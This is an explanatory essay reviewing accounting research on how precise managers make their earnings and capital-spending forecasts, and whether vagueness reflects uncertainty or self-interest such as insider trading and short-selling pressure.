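# Precision of management earnings guidance as evidence on avoiding falsifiable targets

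## What earnings guidance is and how exact it can be

Earnings guidance, which accounting researchers also call a management forecast, is a company's public forecast of its own coming results. Most studies of it use earnings per share (EPS), which is profit divided by the number of shares. Senior managers of a listed company usually issue it, often in the press release that announces the last quarter's results, and it covers the next quarter or the full year. In the United States it is voluntary, and many companies never issue any.

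Companies that forecast their earnings choose how exact to be. They can give a single number, a range, a floor or a ceiling, or only words. Months later the company publishes its actual earnings, and anyone can compare them with the forecast. Researchers therefore have many thousands of cases for studying when managers become vague, how missed forecasts hurt them and why some stop forecasting. These cases also provide evidence on whether organisations avoid targets that outsiders could see them miss, a question that applies equally to manufacturers with emissions goals and artificial intelligence (AI) developers with safety goals.

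The main readers of guidance are investors and the analysts who publish their own earnings forecasts for the companies they follow. The average or median of those forecasts is called the analyst consensus, and investors compare new guidance with it. Guidance below the consensus is bad news even if the company expects a record profit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wrote in its *Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (1994) that analysts regard managers' projections as critical to their own. Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2006) point out in *The Effect of Macro Information Environment Change on the Quality of Management Earnings Forecasts* that share prices move on guidance even though no auditor has checked it.

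Management forecasts are unaudited and come from people with an interest in the share price, but Rogers and Stocken (2002) argue in *Credibility of Management Forecasts* that readers can use the audited earnings report that follows to detect a slanted forecast and punish the manager. They cite a theoretical model by Stocken in which a manager who forecasts repeatedly will almost always tell the truth, provided that the manager is patient, the record is long enough for readers to judge, and the earnings report is informative enough to judge by. In practice this check is weaker, because auditors give a full opinion only on annual accounts, and many companies forecast an adjusted profit figure that leaves out certain costs, which gives managers some say over what counts as the result.

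Numerical guidance is also a small part of what companies tell investors about the future. Bozanic, Roulstone and Van Buskirk (2015), in *Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements*, searched the text of quarterly earnings announcements from 2004 to 2014. Three quarters of the announcements contained at least five forward-looking sentences, but only 37% came with an earnings forecast. Forward-looking statements without numbers outnumbered those with numbers by about 4.5 to 1. Investors and analysts responded to the other statements too, so a company that issues no EPS forecast may still be telling investors about its future.

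### The four forms and the measures of precision

Rogers and Stocken give an example of each form, here slightly shortened:

- Point forecast: "we expect earnings to be $1.00 this year."
- Range forecast: earnings will fall between $0.90 and $1.10.
- Open-ended forecast: earnings will exceed $0.90 (a minimum), or will stay below $1.10 (a maximum).
- Qualitative forecast: "we are bullish about earnings this year."

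The last two forms overlap. Choi, Myers and colleagues (2010), in *The Roles that Forecast Surprise and Forecast Error Play...*, mention the sentence "we expect a loss", which a researcher could record as either a maximum of zero or a qualitative forecast. Qualitative forecasts also vary considerably. "Earnings will be better next year" implies a minimum, this year's figure, and would be proved wrong if earnings fell, whereas no result could prove "we are bullish" wrong.

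Precision means how specific a forecast is, and researchers usually measure it in one of two ways. The simpler way is to score forecasts by their form, with higher scores for more specific forms. Choi and colleagues score a point forecast 2, a range 1, and anything less specific 0. They group open-ended and qualitative forecasts together because telling them apart takes judgement. Baginski and colleagues use the same scores but reserve 0 for open-ended forecasts and drop qualitative ones from the sample. The "least precise" group can therefore contain different kinds of forecast in different studies.

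The code has an obvious weakness: it gives the same score to a range of two cents and a range of a dollar. The other measure corrects this by using width:

precision = −(upper bound − lower bound) / share price

A point forecast has zero width and scores 0. Ranges score below 0, and wider ranges score lower. Dividing the width by the share price puts companies on a common scale, since ten cents is large relative to a $5 share and trivial relative to a $500 share. But forecasts that lack an upper or lower bound have no measurable width, so the vaguest guidance drops out of the data. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.34 in Choi and colleagues' sample, which is a reason to prefer findings that hold on both.

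Precision differs from accuracy, which is how close the forecast comes to the result. A forecast of exactly $3.00 followed by earnings of $2.60 is precise but inaccurate. Researchers commonly treat the midpoint of a range as the forecast, so a forecast of $2.50 to $3.50 followed by earnings of $3.00 is imprecise but accurate. Bias is a pattern across many forecasts, which Rogers and Stocken define as the systematic difference between forecast and result. If a company's earnings come in three cents above its point forecast every quarter, its forecasts are precise and fairly accurate but biased towards pessimism.

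Nobody can calculate the accuracy or bias of a forecast that contains no number, so a manager who gives only such forecasts has no measurable track record. Rogers and Stocken limited their study to point and range forecasts for this reason, and acknowledged that doing so left out a substantial share of guidance.

### What a wider range buys

A worked example shows how much protection vagueness gives. Suppose that managers expect EPS of $3.00, and that the error in their expectation follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of $0.10. They publish a range that extends a distance h on either side of $3.00. The chance that the result lands inside it is

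2Φ(h / 0.10) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a range of five cents either side, h / 0.10 is 0.5, Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, and the formula gives 38%. A point forecast is a range too, if a very narrow one: any result between $2.995 and $3.005 rounds to $3.00, so h is half a cent.

The table adds the chance of a miss, meaning a result below the point forecast or the lower bound. It also shows both measures of precision, assuming a $50 share price.

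| Guidance | Form code | Width measure | Chance that the result fits | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 2 | 0 | 4% | 48% |
| $2.95 to $3.05 | 1 | −0.002 | 38% | 31% |
| $2.90 to $3.10 | 1 | −0.004 | 68% | 16% |
| $2.80 to $3.20 | 1 | −0.008 | 95% | 2% |
| At least $2.90 | 0 | none | 84% | 16% |

Honest and competent managers who give a point forecast will miss it almost half the time. If they widen the guidance to twenty cents either side, they will almost never miss, but investors will learn less from it. An investor who already expected earnings to be between $2.80 and $3.20 learns nothing from the widest range.

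In the last row, "at least $2.90" carries the same risk of a miss as "$2.90 to $3.10", because in both cases a miss means earnings below $2.90. Managers who drop the upper bound withhold information without reducing that risk, though they do avoid the possibility of earnings coming in above their range. They can reduce the risk of a miss without being vaguer by shading, which means issuing guidance below what they privately expect.

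The example assumes that outsiders know the managers' standard deviation, but in reality they do not. If the standard deviation is $0.10, the range of $2.90 to $3.10 fairly states what the managers know. If it is $0.03, they could have given much more precise guidance, and the range they chose will hold more than 99% of the time. The press release is the same in both cases. Choi and colleagues offer the innocent explanation that freedom to choose the form of guidance lets managers show how unsure they are. A wide range is therefore not in itself evidence of evasion, and a study can show evasion only by finding vagueness that uncertainty cannot explain.

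### How guidance became common in the United States

Until the early 1970s, the SEC barred forecasts from company filings. The SEC said it considered them inherently unreliable and feared that unsophisticated investors would rely on them too heavily. Managers still gave forecasts in newspapers. Boynton collected annual earnings-per-share forecasts that the Wall Street Journal reported between 1969 and 1972, and his sample contained 163 point forecasts, 150 ranges and 70 minimums.

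When the SEC held hearings in 1972, many companies wrote in to object to any requirement to file forecasts. In 1973 the SEC decided to permit projections without requiring them. In 1975 it proposed requiring companies that had made projections to print them in their annual filings next to the actual results, and companies that decided to stop making projections to file a notice. Commenters opposed the proposal, and the SEC withdrew it in 1976. An advisory committee then recommended that the SEC encourage, but not require, companies to compare results with earlier projections. Outsiders have largely made those comparisons instead.

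In 1979 the SEC adopted a safe harbour, a rule that protects speakers from liability under stated conditions. Rule 175, which is still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), explicitly covers EPS projections. Under it, a forecast is not fraudulent unless someone shows that the company made it without a reasonable basis or other than in good faith. A federal appeals court had taken a similar view in 1974, in a case about a forecast of roughly $1.00 a share, when it said that a prediction's failure to come true was not enough to sue on. But the 1979 rule protected only statements that companies made or repeated in filed documents, and public guidance stayed infrequent through the 1980s, according to Call, Melessa and Volant (2024), in *Do Firms Get “Stuck” Issuing Quarterly Earnings Guidance?* By 1994 the SEC was citing surveys showing that the threat of mass shareholder lawsuits, real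 or perceived, discouraged companies from forecasting.

Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under its safe harbour, a company escapes liability for a false forward-looking statement if it did not actually know the statement was false, the statement was immaterial, or meaningful cautionary language came with it (Brinker 2012, *Adding Meaning to “Meaningful Cautionary Statements”*). The stated purpose was to encourage companies to disclose more about the future, according to the congressional report quoted in FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*. Opponents called it a "license to lie".

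The third change was Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect in October 2000. Until then, companies had often steered individual analysts towards the right number in private conversations. The regulation requires a company that gives important non-public information to market professionals to give it to the public as well, at once if the disclosure was intentional. In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the SEC warned that an official who privately tells an analyst to expect earnings above, below or even in line with forecasts has probably broken the rule. Companies that wanted to guide analysts now had to do so publicly, which meant researchers could see the guidance too.

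Call and colleagues credit the 1995 Act and the 2000 regulation with the growth in guidance around the turn of the century. Annual guidance peaked in 2004, three years after quarterly guidance began to decline.

Baginski and colleagues compared 1,486 forecasts from 1983–1986 with 951 from 1993–1996 and found that the later forecasts were more precise, with fewer open-ended ones. The trend then reversed in the data of Choi and colleagues, where point forecasts fell from 49.4% of annual EPS guidance in 1995 to 11.7% in 2004, while ranges rose from 42.1% to 82.3%. Choi and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain this shift. That is possible, but the decline came just after Congress had made such lawsuits harder to win, which weakens the explanation. A change in which companies issued forecasts could also explain part of the trend.

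### Four questions for any target

A target is falsifiable if it states an outcome and a date, and an outsider can tell whether the organisation met it. Readers can judge how falsifiable a target is by asking four questions, which work as well for pledges on emissions or AI safety as for profit forecasts.

1. What outcome did the organisation name? "EPS of $3.00" is an outcome. "We are bullish" is a mood.
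2. By what date? For guidance this is the end of a financial quarter or year, with the result following some weeks later.
3. Who checks? The company prepares its accounts under common rules, an auditor examines the annual ones, and any reader can do the subtraction.
4. What follows a miss? The law imposes no automatic penalty. The market may: Rogers and Stocken mention the "liar's discount", traders' name for the lower share price of a company whose managers analysts have stopped trusting.

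Guidance is a good place to study vagueness because the reporting system already determines when the result will be checked and by whom. The main choice left to a manager who forecasts is how precisely to state the outcome. An organisation that sets a goal outside its accounts can usually also choose the date and who checks the result, so it has more ways to be vague.

Whether managers give numbers also depends on the kind of outcome. Bozanic and colleagues studied what managers hold back when the future is unusually uncertain. If managers mainly feared being checked, they should have avoided numbers but kept discussing earnings in words. The evidence for this was weak, because they made fewer earnings statements of both kinds, and the drop was only slightly smaller for those without numbers. They generally made more numerical statements about other matters. Bozanic and colleagues conclude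 that managers worry more about answering for outcomes they cannot control than about making claims that others can verify. A retailer, for example, can safely publish how many shops it will open next year because it decides that number, whereas its profit depends partly on things it does not control.

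## How precision responds to uncertainty and bad news in 16,872 forecasts

Managers who dislike answering for outcomes they cannot control should give vaguer guidance when profits are harder to predict. The first researchers to test this collected small samples by hand, mostly from the 1980s. Baginski and Hassell, in *Determinants of Management Forecast Precision* (1997), studied 922 annual forecasts and found that guidance was more precise closer to the end of the year and at companies followed by more analysts. Bamber and Cheon, in *Discretionary management earnings forecast disclosures* (1998), used forecasts from 1981 to 1991 and also found that guidance was more precise closer to the end of the period it covered. They found less precise guidance in industries dominated by a few large sellers, where rivals could make the most use of the information.

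Two studies found little sign that managers become vague to protect themselves. Baginski and Hassell sorted forecasts into good and bad news by the share price reaction and found no significant difference in precision. Bamber and Cheon found weak evidence that bad news was vaguer, but it disappeared once they allowed for repeated forecasts by the same companies. Choi and colleagues mention one exception from this period, Skinner's study of 374 disclosures by 93 NASDAQ companies, which found that good news was more precise than bad.

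Fear of lawsuits was the obvious reason to expect companies to be vague about bad news, but it is hard to measure within one country. Choi and colleagues used concentrated share ownership to indicate legal risk and, like Bamber and Cheon earlier, found no link with precision. Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002) got a clearer result in *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* by comparing companies in the United States with companies in Canada, where shareholder lawsuits are less of a threat. The American companies gave less precise forecasts, even though they forecast over shorter periods, which should have made precision easier. They also issued more bad news, so legal risk may not explain the whole difference.

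### The design of the 2010 study

Choi and colleagues had about eighteen times as many forecasts as Baginski and Hassell. They started with 27,841 annual EPS forecasts for 1995 to 2004 from First Call, a commercial database. They dropped 5,764 because the company had forecast several periods on the same day, which makes it impossible to tell which forecast investors reacted to. They dropped about 5,200 more, nearly all because the analyst consensus, the reported result or other company data were missing. That left 16,872 forecasts by 2,735 companies, of which 22% were points, 66% were ranges and 12% were less specific.

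Many companies varied the form of their forecasts. Among the 379 companies that issued exactly two forecasts, 46% changed form between them. Among companies that issued fifteen or more, 56% used a point, a range and a less specific form at different times.

Choi and colleagues made four predictions:

1. The further a forecast departs from what investors expected, the less precise it will be.
2. This effect will be stronger for bad news than for good news.
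3. The larger the forecast error turns out to be, the less precise the forecast will have been.
4. This effect will be stronger when the result falls short of the forecast than when it exceeds it.

Choi and colleagues base their reasoning mainly on the risk of lawsuits. Investors can sue if a forecast surprises them, claiming that managers withheld the news for too long, or if it proves wrong, claiming that it misled them. The paper cites a sample of 45 shareholder lawsuits, 28 of which arose from misleading forecasts or early announcements of earnings. A vague forecast helps managers in both situations because it makes it harder for investors to see how bad the news is and to show afterwards that the forecast was wrong.

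They measured forecast news in two ways. One was the gap between the forecast and the latest analyst consensus, divided by the share price. The other was the company's share return over the three days around the announcement, adjusted for the movement of the market. The forecast error was the gap between the forecast and the reported EPS, again divided by the share price. The full equation was:

precision = b₀ + b₁B + b₂S + b₃(B × S) + b₄E + b₅F + b₆(F × E) + controls

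S is the size of the news, ignoring its direction, and B is 1 if the news is bad and 0 otherwise. E is the size of the forecast error, and F is 1 if the result fell short of the forecast. The four predictions are that b₂, b₃, b₄ and b₆ are all negative. Precision changes by b₂ for each unit of S when the news is good and by b₂ + b₃ when it is bad.

The controls included the horizon, the number of analysts, company size, the year, and the volatility of the company's shares after removing market-wide movements. Choi and colleagues ran the equation first without the error terms and then with them, using both the form score and the width measure.

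### Bad news and wider ranges

Managers gave a point rather than a range in 28.7% of earnings forecasts at or above the consensus and 18.7% of those below it. After controlling for other factors, bad news roughly halved the odds that a manager would choose a point over a range.

The raw gap may overstate the effect because Choi and colleagues counted a forecast equal to the consensus as good news, and a manager who agrees with the analysts can confirm their number with a point forecast. When they sorted forecasts by the share price reaction instead, the gap almost vanished, with point forecasts making up 22.8% of good-news forecasts and 21.4% of bad-news ones. They suggest that share prices are the noisier measure, since other things move them on the same days.

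All the equations supported the first two predictions. On either measure of news, the width of the range grew about twice as fast with the size of bad news as with that of good news. The table converts the coefficients into cents for a company with a $50 share price. If the company is otherwise typical of the sample and forecasts in line with the consensus, the equation gives an average width of about 16 cents for 2002, counting point forecasts as having zero width.

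| Change in circumstances | Extra width of the range |
|---|---|
| Forecast issued 300 days before the year ends, not 30 | 9 cents |
| Share volatility at the 95th percentile, not the median | 9 cents |
| Forecast 16 cents above the consensus (the median gap) | 0.5 cents |
| Forecast 16 cents below the consensus | 2.4 cents |
| Forecast 50 cents above the consensus | 1.5 cents |
| Forecast 50 cents below the consensus | 4.7 cents |

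Ordinary uncertainty therefore affects the width considerably more than typical bad news does. But in one forecast in twenty, the gap from the consensus was more than 11% of the share price, and for bad news of that size the equation predicts an extra 39 cents of width. The equation explains only 18% of the variation in width, so it leaves out most of what determines a manager's choice.

The link between precision and news looks like self-protection because a forecast far from the analysts' forecasts does not by itself mean the manager is unsure. A manager may be certain that profits will be half what analysts expect. If such managers still give wide ranges, especially when the news is bad, a natural explanation is that they want to soften the bad news. This fits a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, quoted by Choi and colleagues, in which some finance chiefs said they did not mind "fuzziness"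 in bad news disclosures.

But large surprises also tend to come at uncertain times. A company that loses its biggest customer has bad news to report, and its managers may have little idea how much of the business they can replace. To separate the two explanations, Choi and colleagues needed to hold uncertainty constant.

### What the later error can and cannot measure

The study had no direct measure of how unsure managers were when they forecast, so it used the eventual error as a stand-in. The idea is that managers who know little will give wide ranges and will, on average, miss the result by more. If precision falls as the later error grows, managers are behaving as honest forecasters should.

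When Choi and colleagues omitted forecast news from their equation, larger forecast errors went with wider forecast ranges, especially when earnings fell short of the forecast. For a $50 share, each 50 cents of error went with about 5 cents of extra width if earnings fell short and about 1 cent if they beat the forecast. The results were almost the same when the equation included the share price reaction as the measure of news.

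The findings were weaker with the analyst-based measure. Forecast error and distance from the consensus were strongly correlated, at 0.75, so their separate effects were hard to estimate. Forecast error no longer predicted the width of the range when earnings beat the forecast, but when earnings fell short, each 50 cents of error still went with about 2.5 cents of additional width.

The same equations bear on whether managers are vague about bad news to protect themselves. Once Choi and colleagues let downside errors count for more, the extra effect of bad news shrank by more than half. It remained statistically significant only because they used a one-tailed test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. A good part of the apparent vagueness about bad news therefore overlaps with a risk that did materialise. Managers may have widened their ranges because they sensed that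 things could get much worse, which is honest as well as prudent.

The lopsidedness has two possible explanations. Choi and colleagues attribute it to lawsuits, since investors sue over shortfalls and seldom over pleasant surprises. But managers don't know in advance whether their forecasts will prove too high or too low. If profits are more likely to collapse than to soar, as at a company that may have to write off an investment, an honest manager would also give a wider range when the downside is large.

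Forecast error is a poor measure of a manager's uncertainty in any single case, because each forecast has only one result. In the earlier worked example, the two managers' expectations have standard deviations of $0.10 and $0.03. The less certain manager will still land within $0.025 of the result about 20% of the time, by luck, while the more certain one will miss by more than that about 40% of the time. Judging their uncertainty by one year's error would therefore often rank the two managers in the wrong order.

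Noise of this kind makes the measured link between uncertainty and precision weaker than the true one. It also means that controlling for the error removes only part of the uncertainty, and the rest can affect the coefficient on bad news and be mistaken for evasion. Choi and colleagues partly address this by including share volatility, and by trying disagreement among analysts instead. Their conclusions held either way.

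Managers can also influence the error after making the forecast. Accounting rules leave some room for judgement about when to record costs and income, and a manager who has published an exact number has good reason to use that judgement to meet it. Precise forecasts may therefore have small errors partly because they were precise. For these reasons, the study gives some evidence that managers use wide ranges to hide bad news, but stronger evidence that precision is related to uncertainty.

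### Exact numbers from people who do not know

Choi and colleagues, like most researchers before them, treated a point forecast as the most precise kind. In *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts* (2023), Asay, Hribar and Quinto challenged this assumption with three kinds of evidence.

The frequency of point forecasts had a U-shaped relation to the spread of analysts' forecasts for the same company. Managers often gave point forecasts when analysts largely agreed, less often when disagreement was moderate, and often again when it was high. If point forecasts came from confident managers, they should have become steadily rarer as analysts disagreed more.

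Asay and colleagues then gave a group of sophisticated investors a hypothetical earnings announcement with range and point forecasts. The investors overwhelmingly considered the ranges more informative and credible. Share prices also responded more strongly to ranges than to point forecasts. Investors seem to discount an exact number when they doubt that anyone could know it.

Managers may know something that would settle a disagreement among analysts, so they can be certain even when analysts disagree. This might explain some of the point forecasts at the high end of the U. But investors should then have reacted strongly to those forecasts and trusted them, which fits badly with the other two findings.

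Choi and colleagues' results show a hint of the same problem. Share volatility strongly predicted their width measure, but when they compared only points with ranges, companies with volatile shares were no less likely to give a point. When they used the form score for all forecasts, their equation predicted the form barely better than guessing from the overall proportions of each form. One would expect this pattern if the top score combined managers who knew the answer with managers who had merely picked a number.

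Managers who are unsure may still forecast a single number because it takes no effort. A budget already contains one figure for profit, while a sensible range requires somebody to work out what could go wrong. Another possible reason is that exactness impresses people.

### Narrower ranges after a setback

Hayward and Fitza (2017), in *Pseudo-Precision?*, tested the idea that managers use precision to impress. They drew on psychological experiments in which people who gave precise figures seemed better informed and more in control. Negotiators who made precise offers, for example, came across as more competent to the other side. Hayward and Fitza reasoned that managers would want this effect most after something had damaged their standing.

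Hayward and Fitza predicted that managers who had just missed a forecast would narrow the range of their next one. They acknowledged the opposite argument, that a manager who fears a second miss should widen the range to avoid a falsifiable target.

The sample comes from First Call data on annual EPS guidance for 2005 to 2011. In those data, 89% of the forecasts were ranges and 10% were points. The sample excludes the few open-ended forecasts and includes only the last guidance each company issued at least a month before the year ended. Companies also needed guidance from the previous year, which left 4,728 observations. The average range was 8 cents wide.

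Hayward and Fitza looked at three setbacks: missing the previous year's guidance, a share return below the industry average in the quarter before the forecast, and a fall in the share price when an acquisition was announced. Setbacks should make managers less sure of themselves, so if ranges narrow afterwards, rising confidence is an unlikely cause. They also controlled for the level of the forecast, its horizon, share price variation, the company's past accuracy and the precision of its earlier guidance. Because companies choose whether to issue guidance, Hayward and Fitza first modelled that choice and then adjusted for it.

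Hayward and Fitza estimate that managers narrowed their ranges by 2.9 cents after a missed forecast, 1.9 cents after a poor quarter for the shares and 4 cents after a badly received acquisition. Forecasts that earnings would rise from the year before were usually less precise than others, but the gap was smaller after a missed forecast or a badly received acquisition.

The direction of these results is clearer than their size. Hayward and Fitza arrived at 2.9 cents by reading a coefficient of 0.30 as 0.30 standard deviations of precision. On that reading, other coefficients in the same table become implausibly large: the one for the level of the forecast would be more than three standard deviations, although its correlation with precision is only −0.31. The figures make more sense as cents. The correlation between a previous miss and precision is just 0.03, which amounts to a raw difference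 of

0.03 × 9.05 / 0.50 ≈ 0.5 cents

where 9.05 cents is the standard deviation of precision and 0.50 that of the indicator for a miss. The true effect of a miss is probably well under a cent. That is small for a range of 8 cents, but it still gives no support to the idea that managers retreat into vagueness after missing a target.

Each cent of extra precision was associated with a share return about 0.06 percentage points higher around the announcement, or about half a percentage point for a point forecast compared with an 8-cent range. Hayward and Fitza measured whether prices rise, while Asay and colleagues measured how strongly prices respond to the news in a forecast, so the two findings do not contradict each other. The effect was only marginally significant when upward and downward forecasts were analysed separately.

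Whether this precision was "pseudo" is less certain. Hayward and Fitza did not observe what managers intended, or show that narrow ranges after a setback failed more often than other narrow ranges. Managers who have missed a forecast might also improve their budgeting, which would justify a narrower range. The sample also contains only companies that kept forecasting, so it omits any that responded to a miss by giving up guidance. The statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this.

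### Points and ranges in forecasts of capital spending

If managers often give exact numbers when they don't know what the result will be, point forecasts should be less accurate than ranges. This is hard to test with EPS guidance, because managers want to beat it and may shade it. Davidson, Du Pon and Ramasubramanian, in *Don't Get to the Point. Overprecision in Management Capital Expenditure Forecasts*, looked instead at forecasts of capital spending, which is what a company spends on things such as buildings and machinery. Spending more than forecast is not clearly good or bad news, so managers have less reason to slant the number. Points and ranges are also about equally common in these forecasts, whereas points have become rare in EPS guidance.

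The sample covered 14,410 company-years from 2003 to 2021, of which 51.7% had point forecasts and 48.3% had ranges. To compare the two, Davidson and colleagues measured how far actual spending was from the point forecast or the midpoint of the range. Spending came within 15% of that figure in about 63% of cases.

A point forecast was 9.2% less likely than a range to come that close, with controls for company size, earnings volatility, past uncertainty in spending and the forecast horizon. Points remained less accurate when Davidson and colleagues changed the margin to 5%, 10% or 20%. The midpoints of ranges became steadily more accurate as the ranges narrowed, but accuracy dropped when companies gave a single point.

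Only 21 of 7,454 point forecasts (0.3%) matched actual spending exactly, while about 30% of ranges contained it. Nearly all the point forecasts were therefore wrong if read literally, but companies would be unlikely to keep publishing them if investors expected exact accuracy. Readers probably take "$200 million" to mean "roughly $200 million".

Davidson and colleagues attribute the inaccuracy of point forecasts to overprecision, a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how far off they could be. They point out that companies with point forecasts revised them less often during the year, as managers would if they were too sure of their first estimate. But a manager who regards the number as a loose budget figure would also see little need to revise it, without being overconfident.

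Davidson and colleagues emailed questions to the investor relations departments of 120 companies and got usable answers from 22. Five of the ten companies that gave ranges mentioned some kind of probability analysis, as did four of the twelve that gave point forecasts. Seven of the companies that gave ranges described how they updated their estimates over the year, while none of those that gave points did. The sample is too small to settle much, and the difference in probability analysis could easily be due to chance. One company described a sounder basis for exact forecasts. It had already signed contracts for most of its spending, including aircraft, so it could forecast that spending more precisely than EPS.

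They also found that companies with point forecasts had lower operating cash flow the following year. Forecast accuracy accounted for only about 5% of that link. Certain kinds of company may simply be more likely to give point forecasts, so switching to ranges would not necessarily improve their performance.

### How much of the simple rule survives

When managers give ranges, uncertainty makes those ranges wider. Choi and colleagues found wider ranges at volatile companies and when forecasting further ahead, and Davidson and colleagues found that narrow ranges for capital spending were more accurate. Even Hayward and Fitza, whose theory is about appearances, found less precise guidance where the eventual error was larger. *Uncertainty of Firm Operating Environment and the Usefulness of Management Forward-Looking Information*, which studies annual guidance, also reports that precision falls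 as earnings become harder to predict. A reader can reasonably treat a wider range as a sign that managers know less.

The rule fails for point forecasts. Some managers who issue them have good information and others have hardly any, and the reader cannot tell which from the number alone. This also weakens any study that ranks forecasts by form, since a manager who switches from a point to a range may have started to think about what could go wrong. The fall in point forecasts after 1995 could therefore be partly an improvement, although Choi and colleagues worried that it reduced the quality of guidance.

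Vagueness does not always serve managers' interests. A wide range may soften bad news and make a lawsuit harder, but a narrow one can make managers look in control. A manager's interests can also change, for example when they plan to buy or sell the company's shares, a motive that Cheng, Luo and Yue examined in *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* (2013). An organisation that has just missed a target may gain more from setting another exact one than from avoiding the risk of a second miss.

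## Tests of self-interest in the choice of precision

Guidance tends to be vaguer when the news is bad, but managers are often less sure of the future then. To show that managers choose vagueness because it benefits them, researchers need cases in which the benefit changes while the managers' knowledge stays the same. Managers' trades in their own companies' shares come close to providing such cases.

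### Before managers sell or buy shares

Senior managers often own shares in the company they run. They gain from a high price when they sell and from a low price when they buy. Researchers call these trades insider trading, whether or not they are legal. In *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision*, Cheng, Luo and Yue tested whether managers adjust the precision of their guidance to suit trades they are about to make.

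Tests of self-interest are based on the idea that precise news moves share prices more than vague news. Managers who are about to sell shares should therefore be precise about good news, to get the full rise in the price, and vague about bad news, to limit the fall. Managers who are about to buy should do the opposite.

Cheng and colleagues confirmed that prices reacted more strongly to precise forecasts, which seems to conflict with Asay and colleagues' finding that prices respond more to ranges than to points. Both can be true if narrow ranges move prices more than wide ones and point forecasts are an exception. More than 80% of the numerical forecasts in the database Cheng and colleagues used were ranges, so their result probably depends mostly on how wide the ranges were.

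Managers also have more freedom over how precise a forecast is than over whether to issue one. They have a duty to correct earlier statements, and withholding bad news can lead to lawsuits and damage their reputation. A range that is a few cents too wide is much harder to object to.

The sample contained 10,799 earnings forecasts from 1999 to 2006. Cheng and colleagues measured precision by the width of the range. In simplified form, their equation was:

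precision = b₀ + b₁N + b₂(N × S) + b₃(N × P) + b₄S + b₅P + controls

N is the forecast news, which is positive when the news is good. S is 1 if managers sold shares after the forecast, and P is 1 if they bought. The controls included the managers' uncertainty, investors' demand for information, the company's share issues and the precision of its earlier forecasts. If managers serve their own interests, b₂ should be positive and b₃ negative.

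Overall, forecasts were more precise when the news was better, as earlier studies had found. The link was stronger before managers sold shares and weaker before they bought them. When Cheng and colleagues separated good news from bad, they found a full reversal. The table compares each group with forecasts issued at other times.

| What managers did next | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Sold shares | More precise | Less precise |
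| Bought shares | Less precise | More precise |

Uncertainty alone does not predict this pattern. Managers who cannot tell whether EPS will be $2.80 or $3.20 have reason to give a wide range whether they are about to buy or sell shares. If bad news makes managers less certain, it should make their guidance vaguer before purchases as well as before sales. For uncertainty to explain the table, managers would have to be unusually well informed about good news before selling and unusually badly informed about it before buying, with the reverse for bad news. There is no obvious reason why that would happen.

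### When managers hold back

Cheng and colleagues then looked at three conditions that should strengthen or weaken the effect if managers are acting strategically.

Institutional investors, such as pension funds and mutual funds, tend to monitor managers more closely than individuals do and to demand clearer disclosure. At companies where institutions owned a large part of the shares, managers' trades had less influence on the precision of earnings guidance.

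A narrower range is more likely to prove wrong, so managers who exaggerate their precision take a risk that managers who want to be vague avoid. Cheng and colleagues therefore expected trades to have a stronger effect on precision when they gave managers a reason to be vague (bad news before a sale or good news before a purchase) than when they gave managers a reason to be exact, and found that they did.

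This result shows that managers do not always avoid falsifiable targets, since they gave more precise guidance when precision could make them money. But they were more willing to skew their guidance in the direction that made a visible failure less likely.

The last condition was how easily investors could judge what managers knew. Vagueness helps managers only if it looks like honest uncertainty, because an investor who knew that a manager could have given a much narrower range would suspect that the manager was hiding something. Cheng and colleagues used several indicators of how hard this judgement was, and found that managers adjusted precision more when it was harder.

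The main rival explanation is that the precision of the forecast affects the trade. A manager might give an exact forecast of good news for honest reasons, then sell because the share price has jumped. An exact forecast of bad news could likewise lower the price enough to tempt the manager to buy. This would produce the same results even if managers never chose their precision with a trade in mind.

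Cheng and colleagues tested for this and report that neither it nor managers' choices about whether to forecast explain their results. The three conditions also count against the rival explanation, which gives no obvious reason why managers would bend their guidance more towards vagueness than towards exactness. But managers chose when to trade, and no set of controls can fully correct for that.

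### An experiment with short selling

An experiment avoids this problem by changing managers' incentives at random. The SEC ran one on short selling between 2005 and 2007, for other reasons. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and later buy them back to return them, so they profit if the price falls.

Rules dating back to 1938 made short sellers wait while a price was falling. Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC’s Short-Sale Experiment*, give an example from the New York Stock Exchange. If the last sale was at $28.05 and the best bid was $28.00, a short seller could not accept the bid and had to wait for a buyer at $28.05. Nasdaq had a weaker version of the rule.

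In 2004 the SEC decided to test the effects of these rules. It ranked the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, by trading volume and picked every third one for a pilot group. The rules did not apply to the pilot firms from May 2005 to July 2007, when the SEC abolished the rules for all firms. Because a company's group depended on its place in the ranking, the pilot firms and the remaining control firms should have been alike on average.

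Li and Zhang (2015), in *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior, and Management Forecast Precision*, used the experiment to study guidance. They reasoned that short sellers would now be freer to act on bad news about pilot firms, so share prices would fall further on such news and managers would gain more from making it vague. The change in trading rules would not make managers less certain of their own profits, so extra vagueness would suggest self-interest.

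Li and Zhang started with 864 pilot firms and 1,740 control firms that were in the index in both 2004 and 2005. Of these, 346 pilot firms and 711 control firms had issued usable forecasts. These firms issued 9,305 point and range forecasts of the current quarter's earnings in the two years before the experiment began and the two years after. Of those forecasts, 5,177 were bad news and 2,973 were good news.

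They estimated the effect with a method that economists call difference-in-differences:

effect = (pilot after − pilot before) − (control after − control before)

Subtracting the change at control firms removes trends that affected all firms. Li and Zhang also controlled for each company's usual precision, its size and share volatility, the forecast horizon, the size of the news and the eventual forecast error.

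In Li and Zhang's sample, the average range for a $50 share was about 9 cents wide. Bad-news ranges at pilot firms widened by about 1.5 cents relative to those at control firms, which Li and Zhang report as a fall in precision of about 17%. They found no significant change in the precision of good news.

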